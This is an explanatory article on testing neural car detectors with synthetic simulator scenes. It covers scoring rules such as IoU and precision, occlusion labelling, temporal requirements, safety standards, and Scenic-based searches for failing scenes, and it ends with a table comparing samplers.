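# Testing Neural Car Detectors with Synthetic Scenes: Rare Poses, Occlusion and Overlap

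## What does it mean to test a car detector with synthetic scenes?

A car detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a box around each car in it. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors, usually alongside other sensors, to identify what is on the road ahead. Engineers normally test a detector on photographs in which people have drawn the correct boxes, called the ground truth, by hand. Synthetic testing replaces the photographs with computer-generated images. The tester chooses each car's position, direction and colour, as well as the lighting, and a game engine or driving simulator draws the scene. Because the program already has the position of every car, it can also produce the ground truth.

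### What a detector takes in and returns

Several of the founding experiments used SqueezeDet, a small network that Wu, Wan and colleagues (2016) designed for the modest processors that fit inside a car. Its first layers turn the image into a coarse grid of features. At each grid point, a final layer starts from nine reference boxes of preset shape. For each box, it computes four numbers that shift and stretch the box, a confidence score, and a probability for each class (car, cyclist or pedestrian). The confidence score estimates the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how closely the box fits that object.

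An image of 1242 by 375 pixels yields 15,048 candidate boxes in this way, nearly all of them useless. SqueezeDet keeps the 64 with the highest scores and applies non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box when it overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. This leaves a short list of boxes, each with a class and a score. The network takes up 7.9 megabytes and processed 57 images a second on a desktop graphics card, about twice the frame rate of a standard camera.

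Wu and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI, a public collection of hand-labelled street images. They measured average precision, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real cars that the detector finds). For cars, the detector scored 90.2 out of 100 on the easy cases, 84.7 on the moderate ones and 73.9 on the hard ones, where cars may be barely visible or half outside the frame. The errors they published include mistaking a car's reflection in a window for a real car and missing a car that was partly outside the frame and overlapped by other cars.

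SqueezeDet is an old design. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), describes the families of detectors in current use. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies each one. The YOLO family, whose first member was the model for SqueezeDet, detects objects in a single pass and dominates real-time video. DETR and ViTDet use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and some recent detectors borrow the image encoder of a model trained on pictures and text together. Newer detectors are not always more robust. The review reports that DETR performs comparatively badly on images unlike its training data, and that ViTDet performs well on them only after pre-training on massive datasets. A failure of SqueezeDet in 2017 or 2019 therefore doesn't show whether a newer network would also fail, which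 can only be learned by running that network on the same scene.

### What an average score leaves out

KITTI comes from one car in one German city, Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) complained in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* that no benchmark at the time varied weather, light and camera settings enough to assess a detector properly.

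Average scores can also hide rare failures. If one labelled car in a thousand stands sideways across the lane and the detector misses every one, recall falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which is easily lost in the noise between two training runs. If the collection contains no sideways cars, the failure does not affect the score. Recording more traffic helps slowly, because most new images show common arrangements and somebody must label them. Collecting images of some events, such as crashes, may be impossible.

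### One pass through the test loop

In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure as a four-step loop: choose a configuration, generate the image, run the detector, and store the configuration, image and detector output. The loop stops when it has found a failure, reached its image limit or covered enough of the possible configurations.

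Take a straight road with two cars on it. One carries the camera. The other, a silver hatchback 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, is 30 metres ahead and faces the same way, at noon under a clear sky. These quantities are the scene parameters, and together they fix the picture. The simulator renders it and also works out where the hatchback must appear. CARLA's *Bounding boxes*, a tutorial for the driving simulator of that name, gives the geometry. A camera whose image is *w* pixels wide and whose field of view is the angle θ has a focal length, in pixels, of

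f = w / (2 tan(θ/2)).

An object of width *W* at distance *d* spans about *fW/d* pixels. For an image 1280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, *f* is 640, so the back of the hatchback is about 38 pixels wide and 32 high. At 60 metres both figures halve. To make the label, the tutorial's program projects the eight corners of a three-dimensional box around the car onto the image and uses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points to set the label's edges.

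The detector then runs on the image without access to the scene parameters or the label, and the tester compares its boxes with the label. One box in the right place is a success. If there is no box there, the detector has missed the car, and a box over empty tarmac is a phantom detection. A box that covers the hatchback only loosely is a misplaced detection, but the tester must first decide how much overlap counts as a match. The tester stores the outcome with the parameters, turns the hatchback by ten degrees, and repeats the test.

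The parameters make the search manageable. A colour image of KITTI's size consists of about 1.4 million numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. Dreossi and colleagues described a family of road pictures with three parameters: the car's sideways position, its distance, and the contrast of the image. They generated 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet gave mostly high scores but had a blind spot for cars at middle distance on the right. An early YOLO's confidence fell with distance, and it had a blind area on the far left. As they acknowledged, they used only one car model and one background. A different pair might move or remove the blind spots. Still, an average over the 1,000 pictures would have hidden that the failures were clustered in one area of the road.

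Searching for failures like this is a form of falsification, which means looking for an input on which a system violates a stated requirement, such as that every unobstructed car within 50 metres gets a box. Such an input is called a counterexample. One genuine counterexample shows that the system doesn't meet the requirement, but no number of successes proves that it does. Proof would be better, but Dreossi and colleagues (2017) judged it practically impossible to prove that a network always detects a given object. According to Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), a tester with no particular danger in mind can start with one broad description, written in *Scenic*, of the conditions in which the system should work, and search there for violations. Some search methods use earlier results to choose inputs that are more likely to cause failures. If such a search finds 300 failures in 1,000 images,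 the 30 per cent depends on the search as much as on the detector, so it should not be read as a failure rate on the road.

### Cheap labels, and one change at a time

Hand labelling is slow. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) cite 60 to 90 minutes per image for two well-known street collections in which annotators assigned every pixel to a class. They labelled 25,000 computer game images in 49 hours, about seven seconds each, using data intercepted between the game and the graphics card. The saving is smaller for a car detector, because drawing boxes takes less work than labelling pixels. But a program also applies the same rule to every box, while human annotators vary. Gaidon and colleagues noticed that the boxes in KITTI are usually a little larger than the cars, by a margin that differs from one annotator to the next.

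CARLA's standard method labels every car in the camera's field of view, including cars behind buildings. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2025), in *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator*, call the boxes around these hidden cars ghost boxes. A tester who left them in would penalise the detector for missing cars that nobody could see. To remove them, they render the scene a second time with every pixel coloured by class, and delete a car's box if less than 10 per cent of it has the colour for cars. This removes the boxes of cars behind walls, but it should work less well for a car hidden behind another car, because the front car's pixels have the right colour too. CARLA's tutorial warns that it does not account for overlapping boxes, which many testers want to study.

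Synthetic scenes also let a tester change one condition while keeping the traffic the same. On a real street, nobody can photograph the same instant in both sunshine and fog. Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five KITTI drives in a game engine and rendered them again with the camera turned 15 degrees to either side, in morning and evening light, and under cloud, fog and heavy rain. The cars kept the same positions in every version. When a detector's results change between two such versions, the altered condition caused the change, at least within the simulated world.

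### Where the pictures come from

Dreossi and colleagues made synthetic scenes in the simplest way, by cut-and-paste. Their program pastes a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road. To make the car look farther away, it shrinks the picture and moves it towards the vanishing point. The method is fast and the background is real, but the program cannot rotate the car to show its other side because the picture is flat.

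Building synthetic scenes requires three-dimensional models, and around 2016 the richest source was Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game with a large, detailed city. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) collected up to 200,000 images from the game without human labelling. The game's own bounding boxes were too loose, so they tightened them using two of the graphics card's internal buffers. The first marks which pixels belong to vehicles, but it merges overlapping vehicles into one outline. They used the second, which stores each pixel's distance, to separate them.

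Testers who want to place the cars themselves find the game harder to use, because it is closed-source and offers no way to describe a scene. For *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to create cars, set the camera and fix the time of day and the weather. With it, scenes written in their scene-description language, also called Scenic, could use 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather. The researchers also had no usable map, so they made one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world, turning roads white and everything else black and guessing the direction of traffic from the kerbs. The guesses were imperfect, so some cars landed on pavements or central reservations, and the researchers removed those images by hand. The flaw is small, but it means the data depends partly on human judgement about which scenes looked acceptable.

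Open simulators avoid most of this. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built *CARLA* because commercial games allow too little control over the environment and the sensors. CARLA provides the exact position and bounding box of every moving object. The first version had two small towns, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of light and weather. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls it a standard research platform and uses six of its maps.

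Recent releases of CARLA have changed its images more than its purpose. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a move to a newer game engine with more realistic camera images. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced two NVIDIA tools for the older branch of the software. NuRec learns a scene from real sensor recordings and renders it from new viewpoints. Cosmos Transfer1 is a generative model that restyles finished simulator video according to a text prompt, altering the weather, buildings or vehicles. Both should bring the images closer to photographs. Restyling also puts the two advantages of simulation, control over the scene and exact labels, at some risk. A prompt for fog may change other things as well, and a redrawn car may no longer fill the box that the simulator computed for the original.

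### Training, testing and debugging

Fremont and colleagues separate three uses of synthetic images. In training, the detector learns from the images, which often show events missing from recordings. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found that one simulated image was less useful for training than one real image, though they could make as many as they liked. Testing leaves the detector unchanged and uses the images to measure its performance under chosen conditions; a rainy midnight is no harder to render than a sunny noon. Debugging starts with one known failure and varies the scene to find the cause. Fremont and colleagues started with a picture of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, that SqueezeDet had reported as three cars.

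Most of the literature on synthetic images is about training, and Hofmeijer and colleagues found that their use for testing was considerably less explored. Flaws in the images also matter more in testing. A few badly drawn cars among 50,000 training images probably do little harm, but the detector's response to one badly drawn car in a test can be mistaken for a finding about the detector.

Suppose the detector finds the silver hatchback when it faces straight ahead but misses it when it stands at an angle behind a van. The network may never have learned what a turned, half-hidden car looks like, in which case it would miss a real one too. Or the rendering may be at fault, because of the game's paint, shadows and unnaturally smooth surfaces. The straight-ahead picture is a useful control because it shows that the detector can recognise the rendered hatchback, but it doesn't rule out that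 odd rendering matters only when the view is already difficult.

How to interpret a detector's mistake also depends on its training. For a network trained on photographs, both the arrangement and the graphics of a rendered test are new. The SqueezeDet that detected three cars was trained on images from the same game, so unfamiliar graphics cannot explain its mistake, but the mistake may be peculiar to networks trained on that game. Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt real drives car by car partly so that they could compare the same algorithm's results on the recording and on its rendered copy.

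## When does a detection count as a failure?

A detector almost never draws exactly the box in the ground truth, so the tester needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(*P* ∩ *T*) / area(*P* ∪ *T*),

where *P* is the predicted box and *T* the true one. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't touch score 0. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, accepted a predicted box as a detection if its IoU with a true box was above 0.5. Fremont and colleagues used the same threshold a year later and called it common practice.

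### What a threshold of 0.5 allows

Take a predicted box of the right size that sits *d* pixels too far to one side of a true box *w* pixels wide. The boxes share a strip *w* − *d* pixels wide and together span *w* + *d*. Their heights are equal and cancel, so

IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*).

For a 100-pixel box, the IoU falls to 0.5 when the box is about 33 pixels off. A stricter threshold of 0.7 would allow an error of about 18 pixels.

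At the 0.5 threshold, a box may be off by a third of the car's width, however far away the car is. The silver hatchback is 38 pixels wide at 30 metres, so its box may be off by 13 pixels. At 60 metres, the allowance is 6 pixels. Both errors equal 60 centimetres on the road. If the hatchback is side-on and 4.2 metres long, its box may be off by 1.4 metres. A detector can therefore locate a crossing car less than half as accurately as a car ahead and still be counted as correct.

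Loose labels, such as those in KITTI, can also make a good detection count as an error. With a 5-pixel margin on every side of the car, a perfectly tight box around the hatchback scores 0.60 against the label at 30 metres but 0.40 at 60 metres, where it counts as an error. Simulator labels have no such margin, but a detector trained on hand-drawn boxes may have learned to add one.

### From boxes to precision and recall

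Before matching anything, the tester discards every predicted box whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold. A common procedure then takes the remaining boxes in order of confidence and pairs each with the unpaired true box that it overlaps most, provided the IoU is high enough. Each pair is a true positive (*tp*). A predicted box left over is a false positive (*fp*), and a true box left over is a false negative (*fn*). These counts give

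precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *fp*) and recall = *tp* / (*tp* + *fn*).

Each car can match only one predicted box, so duplicate boxes lower precision. When SqueezeDet detected one car as three, its recall was 1 and its precision was 1/3.

A misplaced box can count as two errors. If the 100-pixel box is shifted by 40 pixels, its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. That is too low for a match, so the tester records both a missed car and a false positive, and precision and recall are both 0. If the detector had drawn nothing, there would be only one error. By that count, a detector that roughly locates the car does worse than one that misses it completely. When debugging, it helps to store the highest IoU that each true car reached with any box. A value of 0.43 suggests poor localisation, while 0 means that no box overlapped the car.

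Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it lets in more boxes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. To avoid choosing a threshold, testers compute average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Suppose a scene has three cars and the detector returns four boxes: a correct one with a score of 0.9, a wrong one at 0.8, a correct one at 0.7 and a wrong one at 0.4. The first correct box brings recall to 1/3 at a precision of 1. The second correct box brings recall to 2/3 at a precision of 2/3. The detector misses the third car, so AP is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve before measuring the area.

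Dreossi and colleagues use "average precision" for the mean of the precisions measured on individual images, whereas AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. The two can differ widely. Fremont and colleagues tested a SqueezeDet on 200 images from the *Driving in the Matrix* collection and reported a mean precision of 72.9 per cent, a recall of 37.1 per cent and an AP of 36.1. The area under the curve cannot exceed the detector's highest recall, so a detector that misses most cars has a low AP even if its boxes are usually right. Because the measures differ, the average precision of 98.5 per cent that Dreossi and colleagues report for SqueezeDet on their ordinary test images is not comparable with its AP of 90.2 on KITTI's easy cars.

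Averaging over images also gives an image with one car as much weight as an image with many. If a detector misses the only car in one image and finds all nine in another, its mean recall is 50 per cent, although it found nine of the ten cars.

### The pass rule decides what a search finds

Searching for counterexamples requires deciding whether the detector failed on each image. Dreossi and colleagues call an image misclassified if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 0.75. The table applies their rule to images in which the detector makes exactly one error.

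| Cars in the image | One missed car | One phantom | One misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails (recall 0) | fails (precision 0.50) | fails (both 0) |
| 2 | fails (recall 0.50) | fails (precision 0.67) | fails (both 0.50) |
| 3 | fails (recall 0.67) | passes (precision 0.75) | fails (both 0.67) |
| 4 | passes (recall 0.75) | passes (precision 0.80) | passes (both 0.75) |

Their images contained one, two or three cars, so any missed car failed the image. In a four-car scene, the same rule would let the detector miss one car, even the nearest, and still pass. The general scenes of Fremont and colleagues had up to four cars besides the one carrying the camera, so anyone who applied the rule to them would change its meaning without noticing. The rule is more lenient about phantom cars, allowing one in an image with as few as three real cars.

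The rule also affects which causes the tester finds. Among Dreossi and colleagues' counterexamples, the three most common backgrounds were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre. They attributed this to dense detail that led to false positives. Under a rule based only on recall, an image whose only error was a false positive would have passed, and those backgrounds might not have stood out. A tester who cares about collisions could fail an image whenever an unobstructed car within 50 metres has no matching detection, and ignore all other errors. That rule would find fewer counterexamples, but each would be easier to interpret.

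### Labels for cars that nobody could see

A detector is guaranteed to miss each of CARLA's ghost boxes, and scene descriptions can add more hidden cars. The 2019 version of Scenic lets a tester require a car to be "visible", but it checks only that the car is within the camera's viewing distance and angle, so a hatchback directly behind a lorry counts as visible.

Very distant cars cause a milder version of the problem. With the camera described earlier, the hatchback is less than 6 pixels wide at 200 metres, so a 2-pixel shift pushes the IoU below 0.5. Resizing can make this worse. Fremont and colleagues captured game images of 1920 by 1200 pixels and resized them to SqueezeDet's input size of 1248 by 384. Unless they cropped the images first, this multiplied widths by 0.65 and heights by only 0.32, so a car 20 pixels high in the game would be about 6 pixels high in the network's input.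 A minimum label size should therefore apply to the resized image.

The label for a partly hidden car can cover the car's full extent, including the part behind an obstacle, or only the part that shows. CARLA's tutorial projects the corners of a box around the whole car, which gives the full extent. Labels built from each vehicle's pixels, like those in *Driving in the Matrix*, should follow the visible part. If a van hides 60 pixels of a 100-pixel car, the label covers the full extent and the detector has learned to box the visible part, the IoU is 0.4 even when both boxes are perfect by their own convention. With this mismatch, the best possible IoU for a car hidden from one side equals the fraction still showing, so every car at least half hidden counts as a failure. A tester who overlooks this could report that the detector fails at 50 per cent occlusion, when that figure comes from the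 IoU threshold.

Counting pixels in a simulator can fix most of this. The tester renders the scene with a separate colour for each car and counts how many pixels of the hatchback show. Rendering the hatchback alone gives the number that would show if nothing were in the way. Dividing the first count by the second gives the visible fraction. The tester can then drop the labels of cars below a minimum number of visible pixels, sort the rest into occlusion classes and report recall for each class. A detector may still find a car whose label has been dropped, and the box it draws would then count as a phantom. The scoring program should leave such boxes out of the score.

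KITTI also has occlusion classes, including "partly occluded" and "largely occluded", but people assigned them by eye. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, checked the "largely occluded" labels automatically. They assumed that if a clearly detected object disappears when it is not near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. They found inconsistent labels in 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program flagged three frames in under two seconds. Some of the flagged cars may have been behind an unlabeled wall or hedge, so not every flag is necessarily an annotator's mistake. A simulator can measure how much of each car is hidden, which is a firmer basis for the classes than judgment by eye.

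### Failures that need more than one frame

If a detector misses a car in 10 frames out of 100, its recall for that car is 90 per cent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 25 frames a second, each scattered miss lasts 0.04 seconds, and a tracking program can bridge it. Ten consecutive misses leave the car undetected for 0.4 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, where several sensors detected the pedestrian but the system kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path.

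Temporal logics let a tester write machine-checkable requirements about sequences. One of them, Timed Quality Temporal Logic, was designed for the output of perception systems. According to *PerceMon* (2021), a formula in this logic can freeze a moment in time, range over the objects in a frame, and refer to each object's identity, class and confidence. Such a formula can require that an object keep its class until it disappears, but it can't require anything about where the bounding boxes are, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues added spatial operators and called the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic.

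One of their requirements is that each object must still exist in the next two frames, if those frames fall within a second. Leaving out a clause that limits the check to newly appeared objects, the formula is

□ ∀*a*@*x*. □ ((τ − *x* ≤ 1 ∧ F − *x* ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃*b*. *b* = *a*).

The first □ means "in every frame", and ∀*a*@*x* records the moment as *x* for each object *a* in that frame. The second □ covers all later frames. If at most one second and two frames have passed since *x*, some object *b* must have the same identity as *a*. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on six consecutive KITTI frames, and its output violated this requirement, which can be checked without ground truth. In the fourth frame, for example, SqueezeDet reported a car with a confidence of 0.58 in almost the same place as a pedestrian, and in the fifth frame that car was gone.

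With the spatial operators, a tester can require, for example, that a car's box overlap its own earlier position by at least 10 per cent over three frames, which catches boxes that jump across the image. Checking any of these formulas requires matching the boxes in one frame to those in the next. On a real recording, this matching is done by a tracker or by hand, and a tracker's mistake can look like a detector's failure. A simulator provides the identity of every car, but the tester must still match the predicted boxes to the cars. The tester also has to render sequences rather than single pictures, which most of the early searches did not do.

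### What a person could still see

A different approach takes human vision as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, argue that a change to an image which doesn't affect what people perceive shouldn't affect the detector's output either. Which parts of the output must stay the same depends on the change. If a car moves sideways in the picture, its box must move with it, but the class and the size of the box must stay the same. If the change is only noise, the whole output must stay the same.

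They tried this on YOLOv4, a detector released in 2020, with one street photograph. A formula that models human vision put the limit of invisible noise at a variance of 0.067, and they added noise with a variance of only 0.001. YOLOv4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car it had missed in the clean photograph. Both changes violate the requirement, though the second made the output more accurate, because the requirement measures stability rather than correctness.

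Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, extended the idea to changes that people can see but tolerate, and measured the limits on people. About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they contained a car. The amount of visible change, Δ, runs from 0 for no loss of quality towards 1; it is one minus a standard measure of how much of the original picture's information survives. Their main requirement is

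*m*(changed images with Δ ≤ *t*) ≥ *m*(original images),

where *m* is a performance measure and *t* the point at which human accuracy starts to drop. For artificial frost, *t* was 0.84. A second version asks that the predictions stay the same, which removes the need for labels; there the limit for frost was 0.91.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, which only name what is in a picture. They write that the definition also covers detectors, with average precision as *m*, but somebody would have to repeat the human experiment with a detection task. The limits also depend on the images. For frost on a collection of very small pictures, *t* was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Because the requirement compares a network with itself, a poor network can satisfy it. In their small illustration, a classifier that is right on a third of the original images and a third of the changed ones passes. A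 network fails unless the results show with 95 per cent confidence that it loses no accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed for noise with an estimated accuracy loss of 0.45 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.61. Because the estimated loss was smaller than its standard deviation, the failure does not establish that noise made ResNet50 worse.

For synthetic scenes, the human standard is most useful for filtering out images that are too hard. If people who glance at a rendered picture can't find the car, a tester learns little from the detector's miss. The vehicle should still handle such scenes safely, just as a driver who can't see through fog is expected to slow down.

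### Errors that matter to the vehicle

The measures so far treat all cars alike, but the consequences of missing one depend on distance and speed. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

metres to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 23 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 78 metres at 100. Suppose the detector misses a stationary hatchback 60 metres ahead. At the lower speed, the vehicle has more than two and a half seconds in which later frames can correct the error. At the higher speed, it is already too close to stop. The image and the IoU can be identical in the two cases.

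A box can also pass and still produce a wrong distance estimate. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the hatchback's box at 60 metres is 16 pixels high, and its lower edge is 16 pixels below the horizon. If the predicted box is correct except that its lower edge is 8 pixels too low, its IoU is 16/24, or 0.67, which passes. A program that estimates distance from the lower edge would place the car at 40 metres instead of 60, and the vehicle might brake hard unnecessarily.

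A tester can weight errors by how much they affect driving. The simplest way is to count only missed cars inside the stopping distance. A more complete method is to run the vehicle's planning software twice, once on the true boxes and once on the predicted ones, and measure how much the planned paths or braking commands differ. An error that doesn't change the plan scores zero. The drawback is that the score depends on the planner as well as the detector. A missed car may not affect the score if a cautious planner would have slowed down anyway, and a new planner can change the score even if the detector stays the same.

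The main argument for judging a detector on its own is that the result doesn't depend on whether the rest of the vehicle happens to make up for an error. A single image also takes little effort to test, and any failure can be traced to the detector. The argument against is that the result may be a poor measure of safety, because radar, lidar or the next frame may correct the error. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety*, a 2021 paper, acknowledges that safety requirements for learned perception are hard to reason about, yet still sets out to derive requirements and tests for the component. That seems right, because without some requirement for the detector, nobody can say what its test should check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the most basic example of what a requirement must settle, which is whether the detector should recognise every object within lidar range or every object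 at least a certain number of pixels across.

### What the safety standards ask for

The international standard closest to this problem is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, for instance because the system can't perceive its surroundings correctly. In ISO (2022), a component's wrong output, such as a missed car, is an "output insufficiency". It may contribute to "hazardous behaviour", which exists only at the level of the vehicle. Some weaknesses lead to hazardous behaviour on their own, and others only in combination with weaknesses in other components, as when the radar misses the same car. Under the standard, a weakness is a "potential" functional insufficiency until somebody has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A counterexample from a rendered image, with no vehicle involved,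 is therefore evidence of a potential insufficiency.

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers set acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is tolerable, and validation targets, which serve as evidence that the vehicle meets those criteria. The standard's definitions give examples with placeholders, such as one accident per "X km" and an endurance run of "Y" hours, and leave the numbers to the manufacturer. In October 2025, ISO moved the standard to stage 90.92, which means it will be revised.

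The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals directly with machine learning. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements, on metrics and thresholds, and on virtual versus physical testing. But according to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed product requirements. Under it, each project makes its own argument that the AI components are safe, and hazard analysis is left to the vehicle level. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of IoU threshold or minimum recall.

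Few worked examples of such a justification exist. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues argue that explicit and concrete safety requirements should drive the work. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace requirements from vehicle-level hazards down to a network that detects lane markings. They call theirs the first detailed case study of its kind.

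For a car detector, the same reasoning might start from the vehicle that needs 23 metres to stop at 50 kilometres an hour. If its tracker needs five frames to confirm an object, at 25 frames a second, the vehicle travels almost 3 metres further in that time. With a small margin, the requirement could be that the detector produces a matching box for every stationary car that is within 30 metres and at least half visible, in at least four of any five consecutive frames. A simulator can check every part of this requirement, but showing that four frames out of five are enough would still take tests of the whole vehicle.

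## How are failing scenes described and searched for?

After deciding what counts as a failure, a tester must choose which scenes to render. Setting every parameter at random works badly. Fremont and colleagues point out that if a program scattered 12 cars over a map with no further guidance, cars would face sideways or backwards, and some would occupy the same space. Arranging each scene by hand avoids this, but it is slow and produces only scenes the tester thought of. The Scenic language offers a compromise in which the tester writes a short program that fixes what matters and leaves the rest to chance. The computer then draws as many scenes from the program as the tester wants. Fremont and colleagues call such a program a scenario, and it defines a probability distribution over scenes.

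### A scenario in two lines

The program below places one car ahead of another. It uses the syntax of the current Scenic documentation and leaves out an opening line that loads the simulator's cars and roads.

```
ego = new Car
new Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)), facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera, called the ego in Scenic. The line gives no position, so by default the car is placed at a random point on any road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line creates the car to be detected. It is placed up to 10 metres to either side of the ego and 20 to 40 metres ahead, pointing within 5 degrees of the road's direction. `Range` makes every value between its limits equally likely, so each run gives a different scene. The car's model and colour also come from defaults. In the library that Fremont and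 colleagues wrote for Grand Theft Auto V, all models are equally likely, and the colours follow statistics on real cars.

Positions and angles in Scenic are usually relative to something else. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, the second car would point within 5 degrees of north, so on an east–west road it would sit across the lane. The road's direction changes from place to place, so Scenic has to position the car before setting its angle. It works out this order automatically and reports an error if two properties each depend on the other. Scenic handles a car parked half a metre from the kerb in the same way. The position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model, so the centre of a bus is placed farther from the kerb than that of a hatchback without any change to the program.

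If the tester stores one random angle in a variable and uses that variable for two cars, both cars turn by the same amount. To turn them independently, the tester has to draw a second angle.

Scenic rejects any scene in which objects intersect or leave the permitted area, and the tester can add further requirements. If the tester names the second car `car2`, gives it a 30-degree field of view and adds `require car2 can see ego`, every scene will show a car roughly facing the camera. Without this line, the tester would have to work out which points on the map have an oncoming lane 20 to 40 metres ahead.

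A requirement can also be soft. Writing `require[0.5]` specifies that the condition should hold in at least half of the scenes. Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.5 and ignores it otherwise. If one scene in ten would meet the condition anyway, 55 per cent of the finished scenes meet it, made up of the half where Scenic enforces it and a tenth of the rest. This works only if Scenic makes the random choice once for each finished scene. If it chose again after every rejected draw, scenes without the condition would be accepted more often, and the share meeting it would fall to 0.1/0.55, or 18 per cent.

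The statement `mutate car2` adds random noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees. `mutate car2 by 2` doubles the noise. Testers can use this to generate many slight variations of an interesting scene, such as a known failure. The variations must still satisfy all the requirements.

### Drawing scenes from the program

To sample a scene, Scenic picks all the random values, checks the requirements, and starts again if any of them fails. This is called rejection sampling. If a fraction *a* of the samples passes, a scene takes 1/*a* samples on average. Strict requirements can therefore make the method slow, and an impossible requirement makes it run forever.

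Before sampling, Scenic removes parts of the map where no valid scene can exist. If a car 1.8 metres wide must be entirely on the road, its centre cannot lie within 0.9 metres of the edge, so Scenic shrinks the region from which it draws the centre. If two cars must be within 50 metres of each other and face opposite ways, it drops every stretch of road that has no opposing traffic within 50 metres. It also removes roads too narrow for the planned arrangement, unless another road is close enough to take one of the cars. This pruning discards only places that would have led to rejection anyway, so it doesn't change the distribution of the finished scenes.

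Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. Pruning cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more in some cases. Rejected draws take little computation because the checks involve only geometry and the simulator never renders them. A Scenic program can't contain an if-statement that depends on a random value, because pruning requires the structure of the scene to be fixed in advance.

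### Fourteen parameters and 10,000 images

Scenic determines which scenes are possible and how likely each one is, but a tester looking for failures may prefer to choose scenes differently. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues compared several methods of choosing scenes, using a more elaborate version of their cut-and-paste generator with 35 road backgrounds and 36 pictures of cars seen from the front or rear. For each background, a person drew a trapezoid on the road to mark where cars could stand, and set the size of a car at its near and far edges. The program calculated the sizes in between.

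Fourteen parameters described each image. Four were categories (the background and the car models), and ten were numbers (the sideways position and distance of up to three cars, and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour). The detector was a SqueezeDet trained on 1,500 images from the same generator.

They tried four samplers:

- **Uniform random** sampling gives every combination the same chance. Some regions get several points close together while others get none.
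- **Halton sequences** spread the points more evenly. In one dimension, the sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, with each new point landing in a gap. Each further dimension uses a different prime number in place of 2. With 14 dimensions the last two primes are 41 and 43, and the first 40 points then rise almost in step along those two dimensions, so the even spread takes a while to appear.
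- **Cross-entropy** sampling starts from a broad distribution, looks at which images did worst, and shifts the distribution towards them before drawing again.
- **Random sampling with a minimum distance** keeps a new failure only if it differs enough from those already found. The distance between two images is the number of categories in which they differ plus the ordinary straight-line distance between their ten numbers, and it had to be at least 0.5.

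A later experiment also narrowed the search to the kinds of scene that had failed before, using a table of earlier errors.

| Sampler | Failures in 10,000 images | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 103 | 30 s |
| Halton | 287 | 92 s |
| Random with minimum distance | 96 | 55 s |
| Guided by earlier errors | 329 | not reported |

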